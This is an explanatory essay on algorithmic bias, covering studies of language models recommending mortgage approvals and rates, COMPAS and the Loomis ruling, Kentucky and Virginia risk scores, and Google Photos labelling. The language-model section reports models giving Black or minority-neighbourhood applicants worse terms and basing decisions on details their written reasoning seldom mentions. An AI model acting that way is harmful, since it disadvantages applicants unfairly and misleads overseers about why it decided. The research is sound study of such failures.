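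Earnest agreed not to use the college default rate or a school's rank in any model, to drop the green-card rule, and to ensure that no later model reproduced it. It must test its models and automatic rules for unfair outcomes every year, and give specific and accurate reasons for refusals. It must also record the inputs, prediction, decision and price for each application, and the repayment history of every loan it makes. Earnest could then compare a model's scores with repayments, which is impossible with a record of past decisions alone.

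### Language models as underwriters

A language model has no lending target unless someone gives it one. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Neither step fits it to a lender's repayment records. When someone asks the model whether to approve a mortgage, its answer reflects what people have written about loans, borrowers and many other subjects.

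Banks do not normally let an off-the-shelf language model decide on mortgages, so experiments that do this test what could go wrong. The best known is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications and wrote six versions of each, with the applicant either Black or white and a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Only race and credit score varied between the versions, so this is a clean use of the intervention test.

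GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. That gap is about the same as the effect of lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. For Black applicants, it also suggested interest rates 35 basis points higher. Both gaps were larger for applicants with poor credit. All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

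A real application would seldom give the model the applicant's race, but it would include a name and an address. When the researchers used names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in rates. When they varied only the city, rates were 6 basis points higher for the city with the largest share of Black residents in each state than for the city with the smallest, and approvals did not differ significantly.

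Adding the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" removed the approval gap and cut the gap in rates from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well. No repayment data changed between the two runs, so the wording alone in effect changed the model's target.

To see whether the higher rates reflected risk, Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 real loans from 2022 to the borrowers' credit scores and later payments. Black and white borrowers fell behind about equally often, though the sample is too small to exclude a difference of several percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo suggested similar rates for Black and white borrowers with similar credit when the application did not mention race, but 43 basis points more for Black borrowers when it did. The researchers infer that the higher rates would not maximise profit. That doesn't quite follow,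 because a lender can profit by charging more to someone who is no likelier to default, as in Ben's case.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, with an even simpler request that gave only a man's race and credit score. One model, Mistral, suggested higher interest rates for Black men with low scores than for white men with the same scores, yet was more confident about approving the Black men. A lender with a single estimate of default risk would be unlikely to do both. Cook and Kazinnik doubt that instructing a model to avoid bias is enough, since this may hide the bias without removing it. They adjusted the models' internal calculations to counteract the effect of race, which reduced the racial gap by a third on average.

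Newer models do not all err in the same direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on up to 2,500 invented loan applications, changing one detail at a time to find details that affected the decision but that the model seldom mentioned in its written reasoning. Five models favoured women by about 2 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 favoured ethnic minorities by up to 6 points, and QwQ-32B, a Chinese model, favoured them by about 2. Developers' efforts to prevent discrimination may have overshot, but the experiment could not establish the cause. Some models also favoured applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English, which could put immigrants at a disadvantage even if the model otherwise favours minorities. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no difference in approvals between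 applications with typically Black and typically white names.

The largest gaps in recent work appear when the applicant's neighbourhood is changed. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a copy of each, changing only the neighbourhood. The new neighbourhood was mostly white, in the same metropolitan area, and had a similar average income. Three of the four small open models tested refused the original significantly more often than the copy. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but 34.0 per cent of the copies.

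These figures probably exaggerate what a lender would see. The application explicitly stated the percentage of minority residents and contained no credit score, so the models had little other information to use. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

Instructions against bias were unreliable here. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but the same instruction slightly widened the gap for another model, Qwen2.5-7B. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner widened its gap to 14.1 points. The researchers put these instructions in a format the models were not trained on, which may have weakened them. The experiment therefore does not refute Bowen and colleagues' better result, but it does show that a lender cannot assume an instruction that worked on one model will work on another.

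The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused the originals and the copies almost equally often but gave different reasons. Among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused in both versions, it cited "other" as a reason for 51.3 per cent of the originals and 7.7 per cent of the copies. A finance-trained version of Llama cited credit history more often as a reason for refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods, although none of the applications contained a credit history.

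## What people and institutions do with the output

The consequences of a COMPAS score depend on who reads it. A probation officer may respond to a score of 8 with weekly meetings and a drug programme. A judge at a bail hearing may set an amount that the defendant cannot pay, and a judge at sentencing may rule out probation. In the corrected Broward County data, 45 of every 100 Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged had no new arrest within two years. Those 45 people might waste some afternoons if a probation officer acted on the flag, but they could spend weeks or months in jail if a judge acted on it at a bail hearing.

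Deployment therefore affects how much harm a mistake does. It can also create a disparity, not just amplify one, if a court treats Black and white defendants with the same score differently. When a court treats everyone with the same score alike, any gap between groups in its decisions must come from a gap in their scores.

### A corrections tool at sentencing

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted it statewide in 2012. Judges also received the scores, and the best-known ruling on that practice is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

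The state accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales: pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report warned courts not to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how harsh a sentence to give. The prosecutor cited the scores for that purpose anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis got six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

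Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said he could not check the score because Northpointe keeps the formula secret. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, one of which listed 12 previous arrests. This only partly addresses his objection, because correct answers still produce a misleading score if the formula weights them wrongly.

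Loomis also argued that his sentence should depend on his own conduct, not on statistics about similar people. Wisconsin's corrections department explains that an offender who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, will get a medium or high violence score even with no violent offences. Such a score may be a sensible reason to supervise someone closely, but it is a much worse reason to punish them for longer.

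Loomis's last objection was about how COMPAS used sex. According to the state, COMPAS compares men with men and women with women. If so, a score of 8 means a lower risk for a woman than for a man, because women reoffend less often. A judge who treated the two alike would be too harsh on the woman, even though the software had ranked both correctly. Loomis suspected that COMPAS instead counted being male as a risk factor. Neither side could settle the matter because the formula was secret, and the court accepted the use of sex because it makes predictions more accurate.

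The court ruled against Loomis but set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores must warn that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody has yet validated them for Wisconsin. It must also say that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing. (The developer had said the same, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).)

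These limits are hard to follow. Judges may still consult the score, as one factor among several, when they assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision. If they conclude that he cannot, the usual alternative is prison, so the score can influence the decision from which the court excluded it. The warning about race doesn't help much either, because a judge who learns that the scores may be too high for minority offenders still doesn't know how many points to subtract, if any.

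Experts have since had some access to the formula. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert witness examined COMPAS in *Flores v. Stanford*, a federal case in New York, but that its owner imposed strict confidentiality. The witness was Cynthia Rudin, who had earlier tried to reconstruct the formula without access to it.

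COMPAS may or may not have lengthened Loomis's sentence. The sentencing judge later said it "would have been exactly the same" without the score. If he was right, the score was not a cause by the intervention test. But he said this while Loomis was challenging the sentence, and people are often unsure what influenced them. Comparing many decisions gives better evidence of whether scores affect sentences.

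### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In 2011, Kentucky changed how judges used a risk score without changing the score itself, which comes close to a clean test of how the use of a score affects decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares bail decisions before and after the change.

Kentucky's tool, which is unrelated to COMPAS, adds up points for the 12 questions listed in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). A defendant gets 7 points for being charged while another case is pending, for example, and 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. A total of 0 to 5 counts as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of the arrest and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge then decided within minutes whether to require money for release.

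From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges require no money from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". Albright (2025) stresses in a revised version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the cut-off was a policy choice. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had previously waived money bail in only 32 per cent. To match that rate, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

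Albright measured how much more often judges waived money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law, and subtracted the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The law raised the waiver rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. Some of that may have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. Albright's revised estimate is that judges had already used the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases, and that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

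Albright argues that a recommendation matters to judges who already know the risk because it shifts blame away from them. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the law.

Before the law took effect, judges waived money bail for 31 per cent of white defendants and 30 per cent of Black defendants. After adjustment for defendants' exact scores, the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Amplification of a gap in scores cannot explain this difference, because the comparison is between people with the same score, so on this evidence deployment caused a new disparity.

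Scores did account for some of the overall gap. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to face money bail, because they had higher scores on average. In practice, they were 9.3 points more likely. The other 6 points came from judges' discretion, though some of this may reflect case differences that the score leaves out.

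This does not mean that individual judges favoured white defendants. Imagine two judges who each treat everyone alike, but who respond differently to the law:

| | Rural judge | City judge |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 90 | 50 |
| Black defendants | 10 | 50 |
| Rise in lenient decisions, for both races | 20 points | 5 points |

The average rise is (90 × 20 + 50 × 5)/140, or nearly 15 points, for white defendants and (10 × 20 + 50 × 5)/60, or 7.5 points, for Black defendants. The gap arises only because most white defendants appear before the judge who follows the law more closely.

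Most of Kentucky's gap seems to have arisen in this way. When Albright accounted for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. In over half of the state's counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30 per cent. Albright speculates that, because Kentucky elects its judges, a recommendation may give them less political cover in racially mixed places. The revised paper no longer lists the racial comparison among its main findings, so these figures are less settled than the overall effect. But Megan Stevenson, the economist who first studied the reform, had found a similar pattern, in which judges with more white defendants became more lenient.

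An increase in lenient bail decisions does not reduce the jail population by the same amount, because some defendants can pay bail and would go home anyway. *Triage Score* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Utah, also warns that a judge's decision to release a defendant may not match what happens to them. The decision matters a great deal to defendants who cannot pay. McKay describes Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a Kentucky judge set in 2018.

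### Judges who override the score

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state's guidelines recommend an alternative to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders who score below a cut-off. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just on either side of that cut-off, who are nearly alike but get different recommendations. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed or imprisoned than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the offenders it favoured.

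Judges departed from the scores most systematically for young offenders. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by only 4. The COMPAS violence score also depends heavily on age, so a judge who showed the same leniency would undo part of its effect.

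Black defendants in Virginia had substantially higher scores than other defendants. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that introducing the scores widened racial gaps in sentencing across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Even before judges had the scores, they sentenced Black defendants more harshly.

The racial gap grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Part of the increase was amplification, because Black defendants had higher scores. Judges in these courts also added to the gap themselves by treating white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

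In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration, the benefits its supporters had expected.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to judges treating the two groups differently when their risk of misconduct was the same. Cases there are assigned to judges almost at random, so the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges helps show how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers used this to estimate each group's average risk. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race to guess at a defendant's risk.

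Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the most direct test of showing judges a score, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It used the Public Safety Assessment, in which three risk scores feed into a recommendation. The trial assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). A court employee numbered the cases as they came in, and the number determined whether the judge saw the assessment, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Whether or not they saw the assessment, judges had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job and family ties.

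Random assignment helps with the problem of selective labels, which is that nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. Suppose that, without the assessment, a judge releases 75 of every 100 people, and 15 of them commit an offence. With the assessment, the judge releases 77, and 14 of them do. Because of random assignment, both groups of 100 contain, on average, the same number of people who would offend if released. With the assessment, one fewer of these people is released, so one more must be detained. The judge also releases 63 harmless people instead of 60, so three fewer are detained.

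In the actual trial, the assessment had little overall effect on decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that seeing the assessment did not make judges' decisions more accurate, and that following the tool alone would have been worse. In 20.7 per cent of the cases decided without the assessment, the judge required no cash bail although the tool would have recommended it. When the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool tended to be harsher, so replacing the judge with the tool would have led to more cash bail. Judges may respond differently to a score under a different experimental design, a weakness of such trials that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* explores with simulations based on the Dane County data.

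These studies of judges show that a score can influence judges and that judges can widen or narrow a gap. But none of them concerns COMPAS, so they don't show how judges in Broward County used the scores that ProPublica analysed. Their use matters there because, as Jabri notes, the county assesses nearly everyone the police arrest, except people charged with murder or other capital crimes.

### Underwriting software and loan officers

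Mortgage lenders usually run an application through automated underwriting software, which recommends approval or further review. An employee then makes the final decision, so a racial gap in refusals can come from the software, the employee or both.

In 2021, the American newsroom The Markup published *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, an analysis of more than two million conventional mortgage applications from 2019. It found that lenders were 80 per cent more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, the economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found an unexplained gap in refusal rates of only 1 to 2 percentage points.

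The two figures look further apart than they are because one is a ratio and the other is a difference. If lenders refuse 6 per cent of white applicants, an 80 per cent higher refusal rate is a gap of 4.8 percentage points, and a gap of 1 to 2 points is a refusal rate 17 to 33 per cent higher. The estimates still disagree, mainly because The Markup used public data without credit scores, while Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo had confidential records that included credit scores and the software's recommendations.

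Missing credit scores can greatly affect comparisons of refusal rates by race. Suppose that lenders refuse 4 per cent of applicants with good scores and 20 per cent of those with poor scores, whatever their race. If 10 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants have poor scores, lenders will refuse 5.6 per cent of white applicants and 10.4 per cent of Black applicants. An analyst without the scores would find that Black applicants were 86 per cent more likely to be refused, although no lender treated anyone differently because of race.

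The software's recommendations make it possible to isolate what loan officers add. In another invented example, officers refuse everyone whom the software does not recommend:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the software, of every 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Share of these whom officers refuse anyway | 5% | 7% |
| Approved, of every 100 | 85.5 | 74.4 |

The gap in approvals is 11.1 points. If officers had refused 5 per cent of recommended applicants in both groups, they would have approved 76 Black applicants, and the gap would have been 9.5 points. The officers add 1.6 points, and the rest comes from the software's recommendations. The 1.6 points might not be discrimination, since an officer may, for example, refuse someone whose income turns out to be lower than the application stated.

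Adjusting for credit scores is right for testing whether loan officers treat equally qualified applicants differently, but not for testing whether the whole system puts Black borrowers at a disadvantage, because the scores may contribute to that disadvantage. Blattner and Nelson found that the scores are less accurate for minority applicants. The Markup's larger figure includes any disadvantage from credit scores, but also real differences in risk. Neither analysis covers people who never applied because a loan officer discouraged them.

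In ordinary mortgage approvals, then, loan officers seem to contribute little to the disparity. Staff can contribute much more where they have more freedom, as when Wells Fargo steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while similarly qualified white borrowers got prime loans. Here too, people caused a disparity instead of amplifying one.

Loan officers may have the same lopsided incentives as judges. McKay notes that a lender's mistake is visible only if it approves a loan and the borrower defaults. An officer who approves a loan against the software's advice takes the blame if the borrower defaults, but is unlikely to hear about a wrongful refusal. If officers react to blame as Kentucky's judges seem to, they will override the software mostly to refuse loans. This is only a conjecture, because Albright studied judges.

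The harm a lending decision does also depends on how the lender explains it. If Goldman Sachs had set the same Apple Card credit limits but given customers clear reasons and an immediate right of appeal, the wives with low limits would have had less cause to suspect discrimination and could have corrected any mistakes sooner.

### Photo apps and testing before release

A judge or a loan officer can stop a mistake before it affects anyone. Google Photos showed its labels directly to users. Asking users to check the labels would not have solved the problem, because asking Jacky Alciné to confirm that the album showed gorillas would have been as insulting as the label. Google's best chance to prevent the harm was before release.

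Two former employees told The New York Times that Google missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to test the photo-tagging feature. If they are right, and more testers would have found the mistake, then inadequate testing was one reason the insulting label reached users, though it did not cause the model's error.

Whether employees would have caught the photo app's labelling mistake before release depends on who tested it. Suppose the app mislabels 1 in 1,000 Black users and nobody else. If 500 employees try it and 10 of them are Black, the chance that anyone sees the mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. With 5,000 employees and the same racial mix, the chance is still below 10 per cent. With 500 testers who are all Black, it rises to 39 per cent, and it takes about 3,000 Black testers to reach 95 per cent. Yet if a million Black people use the app after its release,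 about 1,000 of them will see the mistake. Engineers can improve their chance of finding it earlier by running the model on thousands of photos of dark-skinned people in poor light, where they have reason to expect mistakes.

Some years later, Google's Nest home-security camera failed in much the same way as Google Photos. The camera uses AI to tell whether a person on the property is familiar, and it mistook some Black people for animals. According to a former employee who knew of the incident, Google discovered the error in internal testing and rushed to fix it before customers had the product, so no customer saw it.

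The comparison supports the view that testing can determine whether a faulty model does harm. But the comparison depends on a single unnamed person, and by then Google knew what to look for, which it may not have known in 2015. Testing also did not catch everything. In 2021, a Nest customer complained that the camera had announced his mother when his mother-in-law was at the door. This was also a failure to recognise a person, but it was far less harmful.

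Some mistakes are too rare for any test of this kind to catch. Margaret Mitchell called a one-in-a-billion glitch "the poisoned needle in a haystack". It would take about three billion testers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a glitch in advance.

For mistakes like these, a company has to decide which labels to show, and that decision need not depend on what the model recognises. When The New York Times showed a picture of a gorilla to Google Lens, a search tool that Google released later, Lens found photos of other gorillas but did not name the animal, although it readily suggested the breed of a dog.

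## Whether one cause explains all three cases

The photo tagger, the credit files and the COMPAS score seem to have failed at different steps, but some writers trace failures like these to a single source, such as biased data, a badly chosen target, past inequality or careless institutions. To explain all three cases, a cause has to pass the intervention test in each, so that changing it alone would have removed much of the disparity. It also has to be specific, because a vague enough description can fit any failure.

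### Biased data

The best-known argument about data began in June 2020, after a programmer posted an online demonstration of PULSE, which turns a coarse photo of a face into a sharp one. PULSE uses an image generator called StyleGAN to find a sharp face that would match the coarse photo if shrunk. A day later, someone gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and got a white man. VentureBeat reports that PULSE also turned Muhammad Ali white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair.

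Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". The training photos mostly showed white people, and LeCun predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on photos from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias", according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

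LeCun's full position was more moderate than the tweet. In later tweets collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, he also listed features, the model's architecture, its objective and its deployment as sources of bias. He still put data first. Engineers used to design the features a system looked for by hand, and could build in bias that way. Modern networks learn their features from raw inputs, so he thought most of the remaining bias must come from the data.

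Clark (2020) reports that the artist Mario Klingemann instead blamed PULSE's search method, because StyleGAN was "perfectly capable of producing diverse faces". He and LeCun could both be right, because the result can depend on both the data and the rule for choosing a face. Suppose 100 sharp faces fit a blurry photo equally well. Seventy have a skin brightness of 200 and the other 30 have a brightness of 80. A program that minimises the average absolute error will choose the median brightness, 200. One that minimises the average squared error will choose the mean, 164. One that picks a face at random will choose a dark-skinned one 30 per cent of the time. All three programs use the same data, but if the proportions were reversed, the first would choose 80.

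PULSE's developers also blamed the data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained it on more diverse faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 per cent, so some errors remained.

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) responds to the data explanation by arguing that a model's design can also cause harm, and that changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. Her examples include training length and differential privacy. If a network learns common patterns before rare ones, stopping training early will mostly hurt small groups. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model, so it also limits what the model can learn from a group with few records.

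Hooker also doubts that developers can fully repair their data. As *Bias in the Machine* explains, they would have to know in advance which characteristics lead to harm, and have reliable labels for those characteristics in every record. American credit files omit race, so they fail the second condition. Her examples show that data are not the only cause, but data still matter, since stopping training early does not especially harm a group with plenty of records.

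A more serious problem for the data explanation is that "data" covers several different faults. A change that corrects one may do nothing for another:

| Change to the data | Photo tagging | Lending | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people from the affected group | Probably fewer insulting labels | Little effect on the gap in accuracy | Little effect |
| More information about each person | Helps if the photo was poor | Probably fewer mistaken refusals | Could make the score better or worse |
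| More truthful outcomes | Little effect if the labels were already right | Little help to people with thin files | Would remove label bias, but not a structural difference |

Even the tests that reveal these faults differ. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, compare errors in the recorded outcomes with errors in the inputs. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in a disadvantaged group are reliable, meaning that they would repay a loan, and that a lender's rule approves 40 of them and 10 of the others. Staff had earlier recorded 10 of the reliable applicants as unreliable, regardless of their scores, and the rule approves eight of these 10. The records therefore show the lender approving 32 of 40 reliable applicants, or 80 per cent, which is the true rate. They also show it approving 18 of 60 unreliable applicants, or 30 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.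 A fairness check based on reliable applicants would still work, but one based on unreliable applicants would mislead. When the errors are in the inputs, different checks remain sound.

Biased data are thus a common cause only if adding photos, lengthening credit files and correcting arrest records count as the same change. Even then, the explanation does not cover lenders who charge some customers more for the same risk. *How "Unbiased" AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a newsletter article prompted by the dispute between LeCun and Gebru, raises the possibility that a lending system built on purely unbiased data could still do harm. This could happen if the lender gave the system a harmful goal.

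### Predicting a stand-in

Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer blame the choice of what to predict in "On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B" (2021). Obermeyer had led the study of the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. They argue that institutions often have no record of what they care about, so they predict a stand-in. If the stand-in has label bias, predicting it more accurately does not help.

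Brian Christian makes a broader version of the argument in his book *The Alignment Problem* (2020), which discusses both COMPAS and Google Photos. He describes the common difficulty as a gap between what people want from a system and what it learns to do.

Of the three cases, COMPAS best fits the explanation that unfairness comes from using a poor stand-in for the outcome of interest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that it "is not biased as a measure of rearrest" but is biased as a measure of reoffending. They also explain why designers might knowingly choose a poor stand-in. Rearrests for violence are closer to what a judge wants to know about, but they are rare, so there are fewer examples to learn from. Rearrests for any offence are plentiful but include trivial ones. Even with a perfect record of crime, any structural difference between groups would remain, and so would some gap in error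 rates.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give another example, the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which was meant to predict who would be involved in gun violence, as victim or perpetrator. The police allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects, and it turned out to predict arrests instead. If being on the list led to arrests, part of the fault lay in how officers used it, and a better target variable alone would not have been enough.

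In lending, the argument fits a model that copies the decisions of earlier staff, as Earnest's allegedly did. It doesn't fit thin credit files, because a lender that wants to be repaid and predicts repayment has chosen a suitable target. Blattner and Nelson's models predicted default and were still less accurate for minority applicants. The argument also doesn't fit a lender that overcharges people who compare few offers. That lender wants profit and predicts profit, so the conflict is between the lender and its customers, not between its goal and a faulty measure of it.

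Mullainathan and Obermeyer's argument applies even less well to the gorilla label, because Google wanted to know what was in a picture, and training labels normally record that. Christian's version fits better, because ordinary training penalises an insulting mistake no more than a harmless one. But if a "stand-in" can be a target, a penalty or anything else that falls short of people's wishes, every failure involves one, since a system that did exactly what everyone wanted would not have failed.

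### An unequal past

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in "Bias In, Bias Out" (2019) that the problem lies in prediction itself. Every prediction relies on the past, so if an event was more common in one group than in another, an accurate prediction will carry that difference forward, whether a formula or a judge makes it. Removing race from the inputs therefore doesn't fix the underlying problem. Mayson writes about criminal justice, so others would have to extend her argument to loans and photos.

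Mayson's argument applies to COMPAS whether the gap in arrests comes from policing, offending or both. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai discuss a similar dispute about a federal probation tool that gave Black offenders higher scores on average. One study attributed 66 per cent of the difference to criminal history and concluded that the tool was unlikely to be biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that criminal history itself reflects unequal policing. Mayson's argument cannot settle who is right, because it predicts a gap in scores either way.

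If Black and white Americans had had equal wealth, schooling and treatment by the police, much of the gap in arrests and in early missed payments would probably not exist, though nobody can test this directly. Mayson's explanation therefore works well for two of the three cases, COMPAS and lending. It is less complete for lending, because having little credit history also makes predictions about a borrower less accurate. When a lender refuses a reliable borrower for lack of information, the cause is a bad prediction rather than an accurate one that reproduces past inequality.

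The gorilla label is the hardest case for Mayson. The past can explain why the label was so insulting, and perhaps why a photo collection contained few Black people. But there was no difference between groups for an accurate prediction to carry forward, since nobody in either group is a gorilla. (Her argument fits a model that has learned from captions to link some groups with crime much better.)

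A company can collect the photos its dataset lacks, but a court or lender cannot create a missing history. According to Prospect, IBM built a new dataset partly from Bollywood films, and Google allegedly sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards. The second method was offensive, but it could produce the photos. A lender has no similar way to obtain ten years of loan payments that a borrower never had the chance to make. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* argues that developers often cannot obtain perfectly balanced data because records reflect deep social inequalities. These inequalities are a much greater obstacle for arrest and credit records than for photos.

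### Institutions that did not test

Deborah Raji, who researches accountability in AI, criticised the people who build such systems in response to the Obama picture. "The negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding", she told The Verge, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The test was easy, since a stranger found the fault within a day of the demonstration going online. Raji also recognises other causes. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is (… and what it is not)* (2021) sets out her view that data, models and the settings where people use them can all be biased.

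A test can reveal a fault, but someone then has to correct it. PULSE's developers added a section on bias to their paper, along with a model card, a document that describes a model's limits. These additions informed users better but didn't change the faces that PULSE produced. Similarly, missing tests explain at most why the Google Photos fault reached users, not how it arose.

They explain less about the other two cases. ProPublica and Northpointe both compared COMPAS's results by race but came to opposite conclusions because they used different measures. The New York regulator tested Goldman Sachs's decisions and found no unlawful discrimination, yet some spouses still had very different credit limits. Testing can show that a model is less accurate for people with little credit history, but it can't supply the missing history.

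The complaint that institutions were not accountable to the people affected is more convincing, because Eric Loomis and the Apple Card's customers could learn little about the formulas used to assess them. But a right of appeal might correct individual mistakes without removing a difference in average arrest rates. Institutions can also create a disparity, as Kentucky's judges apparently did.

One could say that institutions caused all three failures, because Northpointe chose to predict arrests, lenders chose what to record and Google chose its training photos. This may be a good account of who was responsible, but it doesn't identify which decision caused each failure. Ricardo Prada, one of LeCun's critics, wrote that "dozens of decisions between the idea and publication" could have given PULSE a better outcome. A more careful institution would have to change at least one such decision,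 though not necessarily the same one in each case.

### Damaging the data on purpose

A direct way to compare causes is to introduce one fault at a time. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this with seven datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS data and a set of German loan applications. They imitated under-representation by removing some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and label bias by changing favourable outcomes in that group to unfavourable ones. They did not change the test data.

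Their main measure is the gap between groups in how often the model correctly predicts a favourable outcome for people who had one. For COMPAS, the favourable outcome is no new arrest, so the gap equals the difference in false positive rates. The table gives the gap in percentage points for five of their eight comparisons. The last column shows how often a model could be used to identify, from the other inputs, which of two people belonged to the disadvantaged group (guessing would give 50 per cent).

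| Data and disadvantaged group | Original data | Group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Group identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 69% |
| German loans, aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 79% |
| US incomes, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 93% |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | Over 99% |
| Skin conditions, very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 89% |

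Removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, those for incomes and X-rays. This is plausible because a model trained only on white defendants will also work for Black defendants if previous arrests predict a new arrest in much the same way for both groups. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a photo tagger that has learned features that work only on light skin. The skin-condition images are the closest of these datasets to photo tagging, and removing the group barely changed the gap there. But that model had to decide whether a picture showed a tumour, not whether it showed a person, so the result doesn't rule out Google's training photos as a cause of the tagging failure.

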